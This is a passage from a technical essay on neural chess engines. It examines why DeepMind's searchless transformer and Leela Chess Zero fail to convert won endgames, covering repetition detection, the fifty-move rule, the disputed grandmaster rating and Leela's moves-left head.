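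The fifty-move rule is different because the FEN includes the count. If the half-move clock read 99 instead of 17, any move by White would let Black claim a draw. The two situations have different FENs, so a network could in principle value both correctly. But it would have to learn this from examples, and human games probably supply few with a count that high.

### Checking one move ahead

DeepMind's remedy works outside the network. Before the engine moves, the program checks whether a move would trigger threefold repetition. If so, it replaces the network's estimate for that move with 50%, the value of a draw. In the repeating game, rook to c3 drops from nearly 100% to 50%, and the engine plays something else. The patch also helps when the engine is losing, because the engine then chooses a repetition valued at 50% over a move the network values at 10%.

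But the check covers only the engine's own next move, and Black can also complete a repetition. Suppose the engine avoids c3 in the repeating game by playing the rook to c6, and Black's king moves to a3. The engine then plays the rook back to c4. The patch allows this because the rook has never stood on c4 with Black's king on a3. Black can now move the king back to a2, which reaches the FEN position for the third time, and claim the draw.

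Checking every reply by Black would catch this case, but an opponent can also force a repetition over many moves, usually by *perpetual check*, in which one side keeps attacking the enemy king and the king can never escape. Suppose a queen is checking the engine's king, which has two squares to move to. Moving to one repeats the position for the third time, and moving to the other loses a rook. The patch correctly marks the repetition as 50%, but by then the other move may be worse. The engine needed to avoid the checks several moves earlier, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot plan ahead to do so.

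The network may still recognise many perpetual checks, because it learns from Stockfish's scores, and Stockfish's search can find a perpetual check from the board alone and lower the score. But a single board doesn't show how many times the position has already occurred, so the network can't learn this from it.

### How dithering makes the blindness worse

A player who follows exact distances to mate never repeats a position, because the distance keeps shrinking. Without those distances, a player who remembers every position can avoid threefold repetition but may still fail to make progress before the fifty-move rule applies.

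The transformer has neither the distances nor the history, so its values barely favor leaving a loop, and they don't fall as the third repetition approaches. With the patch, the engine leaves the loop at the last moment by playing its next-highest move, which may start another loop. King and rook moves don't reset the half-move clock, so it keeps counting from one loop to the next. The patch only stops the engine from completing a repetition, so the engine relies on Stockfish's help in choosing among winning moves to make progress.

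### How much does history matter?

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg criticised DeepMind's choices in his essay "Grand-master Level Chess without Search: Modeling Choices and their Implications". According to *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a forum post about the essay, he made the strong claim that the repetition rule would be very difficult to learn by observation.

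The post replies that giving the network a sequence of boards would also have been strange, because the moves leading to a position have almost no effect on which move is best. It adds that a player can reach grandmaster level without knowing the repetition rule, especially if opponents don't exploit this. It concedes that Goldberg may be right about learning the rule, partly because players have to claim these draws.

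That difficulty mainly affects a network that learns from the results of human games, whereas DeepMind's network learned from Stockfish's scores. If Ruoss and colleagues had given both Stockfish and the network the earlier moves, Stockfish would have scored rook to c3 as a draw in the repeating game, whether or not human players usually claim such draws. The network would then have had examples of the repetition rule, though probably not many.

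The reply is right about most positions, but the rook games are an exception because rook to c3 is the best move in one and throws away the win in the other. History matters there only because White has already wasted several moves. Such positions are common only for a player who dithers instead of finishing the game efficiently. The network's lack of information about repetition may therefore do little harm in general play but still cause draws in the endings where it already tends to play aimless moves.

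Move history is more useful for predicting what a human will play than for choosing the best move, because a person's recent moves can reveal a plan but don't make it any better. *Otter* (2026) describes a network built to predict human moves. Adding the earlier moves raised its accuracy from 47.61% to 52.85% on 1.1 million test positions.

### Networks that receive earlier boards

AlphaZero's network receives the current position and the seven before it. Silver and colleagues encode these as *planes*, 8-by-8 grids of numbers. Each position has 12 planes for the pieces and 2 that mark whether it has occurred before, so the eight positions take up 112 planes. Seven more give the side to move, the move number, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress, for a total of 119.

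This is just enough to distinguish the two rook games. When White is deciding whether to play rook to c3, the starting position is seven plies back, so in the repeating game the network's input includes both appearances of that position. In a longer loop, the first appearance may fall outside the eight positions, but the repetition planes still mark the second as a repeat. If both appearances are more than seven plies old, the input may not show either of them.

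For repetitions, the current position with its repetition marker and move counters is not quite a complete description of the state. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes it as complete, and reports only a marginal gain in performance from adding a few earlier positions. But suppose White plays rook to c5 instead of c4 on the sixth ply of the repeating game. After Black's king returns to a2, the position is new and its marker is blank, yet rook to c3 would still produce a third repetition.

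CrazyAra, a program for the chess variant crazyhouse, leaves earlier boards out of its network's input but keeps the repetition markers and the no-progress count. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) gives several reasons. In theory, the best move doesn't depend on the history, and without it the network gives more consistent values when different move orders lead to the same position. Including past moves also makes a network more likely to overfit a small data set. However, leaving them out removes a clue about which parts of the board are relevant.

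An engine can store some history more compactly by recording only moves. The engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) uses 16 planes to store the starting and ending squares of the last eight plies, whereas AlphaZero uses 98 planes for its seven earlier boards.

Leela also uses seven earlier boards, and its network learned to depend on them for more than detecting repetitions. *How Leela uses history planes* (Cooke, 2018) describes a game in which Cooke's own program sent Leela only the current board. Leela, as White, advanced a pawn to d5 and let Black win its queen with a bishop move to b4. When a standard chess interface supplied the whole game, the same network detected the threat and castled.

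The bishop move works only if another black piece defends b4, since White's queen can otherwise capture the bishop. Cooke tried three different black moves before the pawn advance and recorded the probability that the network's policy then gave to the bishop move:

| Black's previous move | Defends b4? | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to c6 | Yes | 19.3% | 0.31% |
| Pawn to a5 | Yes | 18.4% | 0.74% |
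| Knight to g6 | No | 0.06% | 0.12% |

Cooke concluded that the network uses recent moves to find squares that have just gained a defender. After knight to c6, the bishop move was about 60 times less likely when the history was left blank, although the pieces stood on the same squares.

Another user in the discussion objected that the comparison was unfair because Leela had always trained with the history, and a network trained without it might do better. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes a later Leela network that was retrained to work from the current board alone, but Cooke tested only a network trained with the history. The blunder in Cooke's test therefore shows how an existing network can fail when its usual input is missing, but not how much chess requires history.

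According to Lc0's *Engine parameters*, the HistoryFill setting controls whether Leela makes up missing earlier boards always, never, or only when the game starts from a non-standard position, which is the default. This lets Leela leave the history blank at the start of an ordinary game, as it did in training, but fill it in when someone pastes in a position from the middle of a game. The made-up boards give the network a more familiar input, but they can't recover any repetitions from the real game.

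### Counting repetitions in the search

One user in Cooke's discussion asked whether Leela needed every earlier position, since the three appearances of a position can be far apart. Another replied that the search is responsible for spotting repetitions. A search can check for exact matches with every earlier position in the game and in the line it is examining. DeepMind's transformer has no search to do this.

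Leela's search now scores a repetition as a draw before the rules require it. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lc0* dates the change to version 0.26.2, which came out in 2020. Suppose White has the rook on c3, Black's king is on a1 and White is to move. The search examines rook to c4, king to a2, rook to c3 and king to a1, which returns to the same position. It scores this second appearance as a draw. Examining the same moves again would mostly waste effort if neither side gained anything the first time. According to the release notes, the aim is to explore more promising lines.

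Lc0 has a rule that counts a position's second appearance as a draw, which lowers the value of lines that lead straight back to an earlier position. The rule doesn't affect lines in which White keeps moving the rook to new squares, since those lines don't repeat a position. It also applies only while both appearances are in the search tree. Once the game has moved past the first appearance, Lc0 removes the results that counted the second as a draw, because two appearances don't end a real game. The developers left the rule off by default in self-play.

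Leela can still ignore history when it reuses the network's evaluations, which it stores to save time when a position comes up again. By default, the lookup ignores the earlier moves, so Leela may reuse an evaluation from the varied rook game in the repeating one. The search then has to detect the repetition itself.

### Do networks use the fifty-move count?

Dietrich Kappe trained an endgame-only Leela network called Ender and describes the result in the forum thread *Leela endgame training?*. Kappe gave 10% of the starting positions a random half-move clock between 0 and 99, which improved the network's evaluations more than any other change had. Its evaluations of drawn endings moved closer to zero, for example to 0.2 instead of 2.5, presumably in pawns.

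This suggests that the network learned something from the count. But starting some games close to the limit also produces more draws, so the network may instead have learned to score those kinds of ending lower whatever the count. Comparing its evaluations of the same arrangement of pieces at counts of 0 and 90 would help to separate the two explanations.

Kappe's figures also concern drawn endings, but a shuffling engine needs a warning in won endings, while there is still time to win. The longest wins with king and rook against king take 16 moves, so White has to start making progress by a count of 69. If the network's value falls only at 90, the warning may come too late.

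Another user in the same thread reported that Leela would shuffle its pieces for a while and then start converting won endings just as the fifty-move draw approached. The network may have been responding to the move count, but search alone could produce the same behaviour. Far from the limit, all the winning lines look alike. Once the search reaches positions where the limit has expired, only the lines that waste time score as draws.

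## How much did the failure cost, and was the grandmaster claim fair?

DeepMind's largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that its trouble finishing won games may explain part of the difference.

### Two ratings for one engine

Chess ratings predict results. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score, on average,

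1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, with a draw worth half a point. Equal players score 50% each. The engine's two ratings are 596 points apart, and a player with that much of an advantage should score about 97%.

Both ratings come from blitz, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. The 2895 rating is based on 174 games, and the engine accepted challenges only from humans for these. The 2299 rating is based on 228 games, at most ten of them against humans.

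Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between their networks, Stockfish and several versions of AlphaZero, in which each pair of engines played 400 games. The first version of the paper reports 8,400 games, and the revised version, which adds Leela, reports about 22,000. The tournament can't show which Lichess rating is more realistic, because the researchers fixed the large network's tournament rating at 2299 and rated the other engines relative to it.

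They offer three possible reasons for the gap:

- Humans tend to resign when the engine is far ahead, so it doesn't have to finish the game. Bots play on.
- Most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the ratings of the two groups may not be on the same scale.
- The engine makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely.

Games between humans often end before checkmate. *UniMaia* (2026), a paper on imitating human play, reports that of 711,960 Lichess games from March 2014, about 37% ended in resignation, 33% when a player ran out of time, and 27% in checkmate. The DeepMind paper prints five of the engine's wins to illustrate its style, and none of them reached checkmate. In the one loss it prints, the opponent gave mate on move 61. These games were hand-picked, so they are weak evidence of how often opponents resigned.

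Failing to finish games is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose the engine was 596 points stronger than the bots it faced, and should have scored 97% against them. To score only 50%, it would have had to turn about 94 wins in every 100 games into draws, or 47 into losses. If an engine turns one game in ten from a win into a draw, and so scores 50% instead of 55%, its rating drops by only about 35 points.

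Direct evidence also supports the tactical explanation. Strong players who analysed the engine's games found that most of its losses to bots could each be explained by a single tactical blunder. But a won game that the engine fails to finish usually ends in a draw, and a rating doesn't separate points lost through draws from points lost through defeats.

No published test isolates how much the failure to finish won games lowers the engine's rating. In its Lichess games, the engine had help from Stockfish in won positions and from a check for repetitions, so the network alone might have rated below 2299. Ruoss and colleagues don't report ratings without this help or how many won positions the engine failed to win.

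### What puzzle scores leave out

The network solved 93.5% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, but a network could score this well and still dither. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, explain that the solution to a Lichess puzzle consists of "only moves", meaning that any other move would make the player's position considerably worse (except at checkmate, where any mating move counts). Dithering happens when many moves win, so puzzles leave out most of the positions where it would occur. A puzzle also stops at the end of its solution, even if the player still has a won game to finish.

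Agreement with Stockfish's top move is no better a test, because the labels rate all forced mates equally. A network can lose credit for playing the fastest mate and gain credit for a slower one. The test also scores each position separately, so it doesn't show whether a series of good moves made progress toward a win.

In the first version of the paper, AlphaZero with search solved 95.8% of the puzzles, only 2.3 percentage points more than the transformer. But its tournament rating was 2502, about 200 points higher. Puzzle scores clearly don't measure a lot of what wins games, although the comparison doesn't show how much of that is the ability to finish won games.

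*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tested 12 language models on 119 Chinese chess positions in which the model's side could force checkmate, with a strong engine defending. When the models could see the updated board after every move, they began with the reference engine's preferred move in 26.1% of trials. They won only 13.9% of those trials.

This supports the point about measurement, but the models mostly failed in a different way from DeepMind's transformer. In about 73% of all trials with an updated board, the defending engine checkmated the model or left it without a legal move. Most positions were races in which one slow move could let the defender mate first, so a model had little chance to shuffle.

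### The dispute over the rating

The forum post *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* questioned whether a Lichess rating of 2895 showed grandmaster strength. The grandmaster title requires a FIDE rating of 2500, and the post's guess was that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher, with more uncertainty near the top. If so, 2895 might only just correspond to grandmaster level, and 2299 to a FIDE rating of about 2000.

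The author also doubted that the human opponents were typical. Lichess doesn't pair bots with people automatically, so a person has to look for a bot and challenge it. DeepMind had recruited strong players to comment on the engine's games but had not tested the engine against them.

One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the engine had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz. It had lost only 2 of 365 games against humans, who ranged from beginners to grandmasters. The critic accepted this and added an update to the top of the post. Another commenter, who plays regularly on Lichess, wrote that most grandmasters have blitz ratings of about 2600 to 2800 on the site, which would put the engine above them.

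The 6–0 result is good evidence, even though it involves only one grandmaster. A player has at most a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six games against an equally strong opponent. The record of 2 losses in 365 games is less informative about finishing won games, because it doesn't include the number of draws.

Other commenters asked for comparisons with Leela's best networks, and for either slower games against strong humans or a clear statement that the claim was about blitz. Speed matters because extra time helps humans but not a network that evaluates each legal move once. The revised paper compares the transformer with Leela and says that the grandmaster claim "currently holds only against human opponents". The claim is fair when limited to blitz games against humans.

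### Did Stockfish's help undermine "without search"?

The first version's title claimed grandmaster-level chess without search, yet Stockfish sometimes searched for the best of the network's winning moves. One can reasonably object that finishing a game is part of playing it, since a grandmaster with king and rook against king has to give mate without help and gets only half a point for failing. Hamara and colleagues, whose own engine SOLIS has the same problem, write that the DeepMind team "sidestepped" it by consulting Stockfish.

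Stockfish's help was limited, because it chose only among moves that the network had already rated as winning. By then the network had done the difficult part, which was reaching a winning position, and many human opponents would have resigned.

Stockfish's help hardly affects the evidence that a network can learn to judge positions at grandmaster level. But 2895 is not, strictly speaking, the rating of a program that never searches, because the program sometimes relied on Stockfish, which does. How far the rating would fall without Stockfish is unknown. The help probably mattered more against bots than against humans, because bots make the engine play to the end.

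### Leela's networks without search

The first version of the paper called the transformer the strongest chess engine without explicit search, to the researchers' knowledge, but did not compare it with Leela. Later that month, Lc0 (2024), the project behind Leela, tested its own networks on 1,000 difficult Lichess puzzles. Its newest networks did significantly better than DeepMind's. The best did so even when it played the move its policy rated highest, which takes one run of the network instead of one for every legal move. However, Lc0 took DeepMind's scores from the published paper instead of testing the transformer on the same 1,000 puzzles, and it reported no games.

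The revised DeepMind paper later added a Leela network called T82 to its tournament. Also later, in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) played 1,000 games between their agents and DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network. Their largest model, a Chessformer with 243 million parameters, learned from games that an earlier network of the same kind had played against itself.

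| Network | How it chooses a move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's transformer | Highest action-value | 2299 |
| Leela T82 | Policy only | 2292 |
| Leela T82 | Best value after each legal move | 2418 |
| Chessformer | Policy only | 2347 |
| Chessformer | Best value after each legal move | 2385 |

The fairest comparison is between engines that evaluate every legal move, as DeepMind's does. Leela's T82 is 119 points ahead, which corresponds to a score of about 66% against the transformer. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela's networks are stronger without search, but point out that the Leela project mainly aims for strength and adapts its networks to chess. They wanted to find out how well a standard transformer could imitate Stockfish.

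Finishing ability could account for some of Leela's lead, since its networks receive earlier boards and can detect some repetitions, but the ratings don't separate this from better play elsewhere in the game. The Chessformer's policy solved 93.5% of the puzzles, the same share as DeepMind's network, with about a thirtieth of the computation, yet it was 48 points stronger in games. Monroe and Chalmers don't report how many won positions either network failed to win.

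### Do later models report how often they finish?

Researchers working on neural chess engines in 2025 and 2026 have mostly continued to report ratings, puzzle scores and overall results. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested BT4, one of Leela's strongest transformers, using only its policy. BT4 solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-fives, and won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

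Mate puzzles are a closer test of whether a network can finish a won game, but they don't show whether a network that misses the solution would still have won more slowly. Lin and colleagues also describe a position in which White's queen can give mate in one move. BT4 gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%, so an engine that always played BT4's top choice would have missed the mate.

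Draw rates are another clue to how much the failure cost. SOLIS, which searches a few plies ahead, drew 1,111 of 2,800 games (about 40%) against weakened versions of Stockfish when its larger network searched two plies. Hamara and colleagues print a game from a deeper, five-ply setting in which SOLIS reached a winning endgame and then allowed a draw by repetition. They don't report how many of the other draws came from won positions.

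*ChessArena* (2025), a competition for language models, reports that Seed-Coder-8B-Chess, a model trained on chess, drew 19 games, 11 by stalemate and 6 by fivefold repetition. Stalemates often happen when a winning player gets careless, but these totals don't show who was ahead.

The closest comparison with DeepMind's engine is a transformer of the same size that Mészáros and colleagues trained on DeepMind's data to copy Stockfish's moves. It always played the move it rated highest. On Lichess it drew 41% of 100 bullet games, which are faster than blitz, and 35% of 55 blitz games. In *UniMaia*'s sample of human games from 2014, only about 3% were draws.

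The researchers write that their network is "easily drawn by threefold repetition" because its only input is the current board. But they don't report how many of the draws came from won positions. The network was also much weaker than DeepMind's, with a bullet rating of about 1550. The researchers removed positions with extra promoted pieces, such as a third queen, from the training data, which may have made the network worse at some won endings.

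The same network drew only 5% of its 500 games, or about 25, in a tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish. It scored 61%, so it must have won about 290. Even if it had a winning position in every game it drew, it converted roughly nine in ten of its winning positions, not counting any games it went on to lose.

Mészáros and colleagues attribute the low draw rate to Stockfish's ability to detect repetitions. This could explain why Stockfish avoided draws when it was ahead. But when it was behind, it should have played for them, and an indecisive opponent would have given it many chances. The weakened Stockfish may have blundered into mate before a repetition occurred.

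## Why did Leela Chess Zero shuffle in won endgames although it searches?

Until its developers added the moves-left head in 2020, Leela's search compared moves only by their expected results, so it did not prefer the faster of two wins, however many positions it examined. Stockfish's search finishes won games because it gives a nearer mate a higher score.

### How the search chooses a move

Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree through repeated *simulations*. Each one starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest Q + U at every step until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the value into the Q of every move along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

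Q is therefore the average value found below a move so far. U is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

U = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the move's *prior*, the probability that the network's policy gives it. n is the number of visits to the move so far, N is the total number of visits to all the moves in the position, and c is a constant. The bonus grows with the prior and shrinks as n increases. Haque and colleagues explain that Q dominates the sum when n is large.

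When its search ends, Leela plays the move with the most visits, because a high Q based on only a few visits may be a fluke. In the forum discussion *LC0 and MultiPV*, gordonr (2023) accepted this reason but found that, on one set of test positions, the rule seemed to cause a long delay while a move collected enough visits.

Now suppose White has two winning moves, both with a Q of 0.99. Move A shuffles a rook and has a prior of 0.6. Move B starts a mate in 3 and has a prior of 0.4. Since Q, c and √N are the same for both, each simulation goes to the move with the larger P / (1 + n):

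| Simulation | A: 0.6 / (1 + n) | B: 0.4 / (1 + n) | Move visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | A |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.400 | B |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.200 | A |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | A (tie) |
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.200 | B |
| 6 | 0.150 | 0.133 | A |
| 7 | 0.120 | 0.133 | B |
| 8 | 0.120 | 0.100 | A |

After eight simulations, A has five visits and B has three. After 1,000, they have about 600 and 400, the same proportions as the priors, and Leela plays the shuffling move. A longer search picks the same move as long as the Q values stay tied.

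Even a proven mate may not be enough. Suppose B gives mate at once, so that its Q is exactly 1.00, while A stays at 0.99. If c is 2, B draws level with A only when the extra 0.01 in Q makes up for its smaller bonus. With N/2 visits each, that means:

2 × (0.6 − 0.4) × √N / (N/2) = 0.01

0.8 / √N = 0.01

N = 6,400

Under this plain rule, a search of 1,000 simulations would find the mate on its first visit to B and still play A.

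Training doesn't correct the preference either. AlphaZero's method, which Leela copies, adjusts the policy to match the share of visits each move received. In the tied example, the visits split 60 to 40 and the policy already gives 0.6 and 0.4, so training leaves it unchanged. Random noise in self-play could shift these numbers, but it is as likely to favour the slower win as the faster one.

### When the search rescues the engine

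Search works well when two moves lead to different results. Haque and colleagues describe a position in which White has the king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has the king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Advancing the pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The network wrongly gave a higher value to the position after the king move (0.1457) than to the one after the pawn move (0.1053), and Leela chose the king move with anything up to 1,600 simulations.

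At about 2,200 simulations, the tree below the pawn move reached positions in which both pawns have become queens and White wins Black's queen with a check. The network valued these positions at more than 0.99. The pawn move's Q rose sharply, and from 2,700 simulations onwards Leela played it. Meanwhile, the values deep below the king move had fallen towards zero.

The values of two winning moves never separate like this. Both climb towards 1 as the tree gets deeper, and both are exactly 1 once the search has worked out a mate in 3 after one move and a mate in 5 after the other. The move with the faster mate has the higher value only while the search has reached that mate but still relies on estimates of 0.99 for the other move.

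Even that advantage appears slowly, because Q is an average over visits. If 99 visits below a move return 0.99 and one reaches mate, which counts as 1, Q rises only to 0.9901. Stockfish's minimax search adopts the mate score as soon as it has shown that the defender can't escape.

Ties also keep the search tree shallow. Suppose White has about 20 reasonable moves and Black has 4 replies, with the priors spread evenly. There are then 80 lines after two plies and 6,400 after four, so 1,600 simulations can't cover even four plies, and a mate in 3 takes five. The search goes deeper if the policy puts most of its prior weight on a few moves, but this helps only if those moves lead to mate. Jesse Jordache, one of Leela's users, thought its search suffered from too many reasonable moves in open positions with queens on the board.

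In June 2019, version 0.21.2 added sticky endgames, a feature that improved Leela's play only after its search had found a checkmate. Peter Berger discussed the release in the forum thread *Playing the endgame like a boss !!* (2019). He had just watched Leela try to mate with two rooks against one, and called it "a painful thing to watch".

### Giving pieces away to reach a certain win

Some of Leela's strangest moves resulted from more accurate position values. *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018), a post on the Leela Chess Zero blog, describes what happened when version 0.17.0 began to use endgame tablebases. It looked up only results, not the distance to zeroing, and only for positions immediately after a capture or a pawn move.

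Suppose Leela has a seven-piece position with a 99% chance of winning. By giving away a piece, it can reach a six-piece position that the tablebase lists as won, which counts as 100%. The search picks the move with the higher value, so Leela gives up the piece. It then has to play the new ending without the tablebase until the next capture or pawn move, and that ending may be much harder to win. According to the blog post, tablebases improved Leela's play on average, but it was "not rare" for Leela to get a worse result than it would have without them.

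This probably explains a well-known game against the engine Chiron, in which Leela sacrificed queens and promoted pawns to a rook and a knight. In *Theory*, a Chess.com post, SmurfOnSteroids suggested that Leela was saving effort by clearing the board and avoiding positions where it might accidentally give stalemate. Teo222 replied that the programmers had added the tablebase results incorrectly, so Leela could identify winning positions but couldn't follow the shortest way to win them. Teo222's explanation fits the project's account. The stalemate theory would require a reward for saving calculation, which neither Q nor U contains.

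A version of Komodo that used Monte Carlo tree search also shuffled in endgames, according to the user carldaman in a 2020 discussion of Leela's endgame technique. carldaman wrote that Komodo's programmers blamed the combination of this search with the Syzygy tablebases. This is second-hand evidence, but it suggests that Leela's network wasn't the only cause.

### Ugly or costly?

Leela failed to win some won games in 2018. That September, whereagles (2018) asked in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* why it had outplayed Komodo in the middlegame but not won. The game was played in Chess.com's Computer Chess Championship, where Leela finished the second stage fourth of eight, a point behind Komodo.

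Leela Chess Zero's *CCCC stage 2 ended. Leela 4th with a good performance! Stockfish undefeated!* (2018) lists eight games in which Leela missed wins. Leela missed seven chances to beat Komodo, three late in the middlegame and four in the endgame. It also reached a won endgame against Stockfish, then made a move that turned it into a dead draw. The post estimates that Leela would have won at least three more games with tablebases, which the organisers had switched off.

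These were errors rather than shuffling, although shuffling gives an engine more chances to make them. A user who replied to whereagles listed two other causes, poor time management and a bug in the fifty-move rule that had affected almost all of the network's training.

By 2020 Leela had much stronger networks, and its users disagreed about whether it still had a problem in endgames. In the forum thread *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), Dietrich Kappe, who had trained the endgame network Ender, wrote that Leela's results were already good and "the games are just ugly". Another user, glbchess64, said that complaints about weak endgame play were fair for older networks but not for the current ones. Giving away a piece doesn't lower an engine's rating if the result stays the same. MOBMAT made a similar point elsewhere, writing that in a tournament it doesn't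 matter whether a move leads to mate in 10 or mate in 30, as long as the engine plays the line correctly.

Jack Lo disagreed and named five drawn games from Leela's 2020 championship match against Stockfish. In each, Leela had a big advantage as White, and Stockfish also evaluated the position that way. Leela won the match 52½–47½, and winning those five games would have made the score 55–45. But because a big advantage isn't always enough to win, these games don't show that Leela failed to finish won positions.

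Jack Lo also tested the engines on 100 endgame puzzles. Stockfish 11 solved 97 and Leela solved 74. glbchess64 objected that puzzles often depend on deep calculation, which suits Stockfish, while practical endgames also require planning.

The best evidence that shuffling did little harm comes from matches described by glbchess64, which started from positions in human games with between 6 and 32 pieces. A Leela network that examined one position per move did better against Stockfish in endgames and openings than in middlegames. The pattern was the same but weaker when Leela examined 1,000 positions per move and Stockfish a million. The engines had no tablebases, and games continued even when one side was clearly winning, so Leela had to checkmate Stockfish to win. If shuffling had often led to draws, Leela's endgame results should have been worse.

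glbchess64 warned that these were few positions per move and that more tests were needed. Endgames with queens were also an exception, with Leela about 20 rating points worse there than in other endgames. According to glbchess64, tablebases added only about 10 points to Leela's rating overall, or roughly 1.4 points in every 100 games against an equal opponent. This is an informal estimate, but it suggests that failures in endings with few pieces had become cheap by 2020.

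Averages like this can hide a failure that matters to someone studying one position. A user in *Endgame analysis* reported that Leela, with networks from its T60 training run, could throw away a win when it had many ways to win. The user recommended Stockfish or an older Leela network for analysing endgames.

### Twenty million positions, one move each

Haque, Wei and Müller's 2021 study is the most thorough test of Leela's endgame moves. It covers nine endings with three or four pieces, leaving out four-piece endings in which three pieces face a lone king or one side can never win. The researchers tested every distinct legal position in these nine endings where the available moves led to at least two different results, about 20.7 million in all.

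They used version 0.27 of Leela with two networks from the T60 run. The weak one had received 60 training updates after starting from random play. The strong one was the best available in early May 2021. In each position, each network chose a move from its policy alone, then with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. Only moves that worsened the result counted as mistakes.

| Ending | Positions | Weak, policy | Weak, 400 | Strong, policy | Strong, 400 | Strong, 1,600 |
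|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn v. lone king | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v. lone king | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook v. lone king | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v. queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen v. rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook v. rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn v. pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
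| Pawn v. queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn v. rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

(Both sides also have a king.)

Search removed nearly all of the strong network's mistakes. In pawn against pawn, its policy alone made mistakes in 20,884 positions, or about 0.44%. That fell to 423 with 400 simulations and to 52 with 1,600. Training helped about as much as search did. With 1,600 simulations, the weak network still made 19,066 mistakes in that ending, nearly as many as the strong network made without search.

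The policy's error rate depended more on how many positions there were at a given distance from the end of the game than on the distance itself. It was highest at distances with few positions, which the network had presumably seen less often in training. In queen against rook, search with 400 simulations corrected every policy mistake at short distances. The remaining mistakes were all in longer wins and in draws where a wrong move loses only after many plies.

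Haque and colleagues also tested a sample of 830,716 positions with queen and rook against queen, where 1,600 simulations cut the error rate from 1.86% to 0.03%. In one position, though, more search made the choice worse for a while. The search chose a winning move for its first 36 simulations, then chose drawing moves until it had run 80,187. The network overvalued the positions that followed the drawing moves, and averaging more of these values didn't help for a long time.

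As the rook's loop showed, a perfect score on this test doesn't rule out shuffling. In the longest win with queen and rook against queen, for example, mate is 131 plies away. Leela chose a winning king move from the start of its search, but the experiment ended after that move, and Leela would have to find 65 more to win the game.

The strong network also had a moves-left head, which the weak one lacked, so its results don't represent the Leela that users complained about in 2018 and 2019. Haque and colleagues left the question of distance to mate for future work, along with how often Leela would run into the fifty-move rule.

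A 2023 follow-up from the same university, Sadmine, Husna and Müller's *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared Leela 0.29.0 with Stockfish 15.1 on 17 endings with three to five pieces. It didn't address either question. It again counted only moves that changed the result, and it set the fifty-move count to zero in every position.

Without search, Leela's network made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, against 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish's. Stockfish did better in the simplest endings. With rook against a lone king, it made no mistakes in 21,959 won positions, while Leela made 23. Sadmine and colleagues probably used a weaker Leela network than the 2021 study, whose strong network made no mistakes in that ending, because they set both engines to a rating of 2850 to make the comparison fair. When the engines searched 400 positions, both made far fewer mistakes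 in the four endings the researchers retested, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish.

Leela's users had already built a test that could detect shuffling. *Ender 62 Released* (2018), a discussion of Kappe's endgame network, describes a benchmark for queen against a lone king that scored optimal moves separately from moves that merely won.

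## How does Leela's moves-left head make it prefer the shorter win?

Two winning moves have almost the same expected result, so Leela's search needed another way to choose between them. The moves-left head estimates how many plies remain in the game. The search uses this estimate to give a small bonus to moves that bring the predicted end closer when Leela is clearly winning, and to moves that delay it when Leela is clearly losing.

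Henrik Forstén explained the purpose of the head in early 2020, in the discussion of pull request 961, a proposed change to Leela's code that Haque and colleagues cite. The first release to support it followed in May. The announcement, Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020), lists four potential uses:

- The search could take a shorter route to a win, which the developers hoped would reduce shuffling.
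- Training games played with the same preference could teach the network to avoid shuffling moves even when the search ignores the head.
- Leela could divide its thinking time better.
- People could look at the estimate themselves.

### What the head learns to predict

The moves-left head is a third output of the network, next to the policy and the value. Its training target is the number of plies left in the self-play game. After 80 plies of a 120-ply game, the target is 40.

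Leela's training code measures errors in the moves-left estimate with a *Huber loss*, which grows with the square of the error up to 10 plies and linearly after that. An error of 40 plies gives 7 times the loss of an error of 10, whereas a squared loss would give 16 times. A few extremely long games therefore raise the estimates less than they would with a squared loss.

The target measures how long Leela's own games last, which can be very different from the distance to mate. Suppose White can mate at once, but Leela finds the mate only one time in ten. The other nine times it shuffles, and the same position comes back two plies later. If *E* is the average number of plies left, then:

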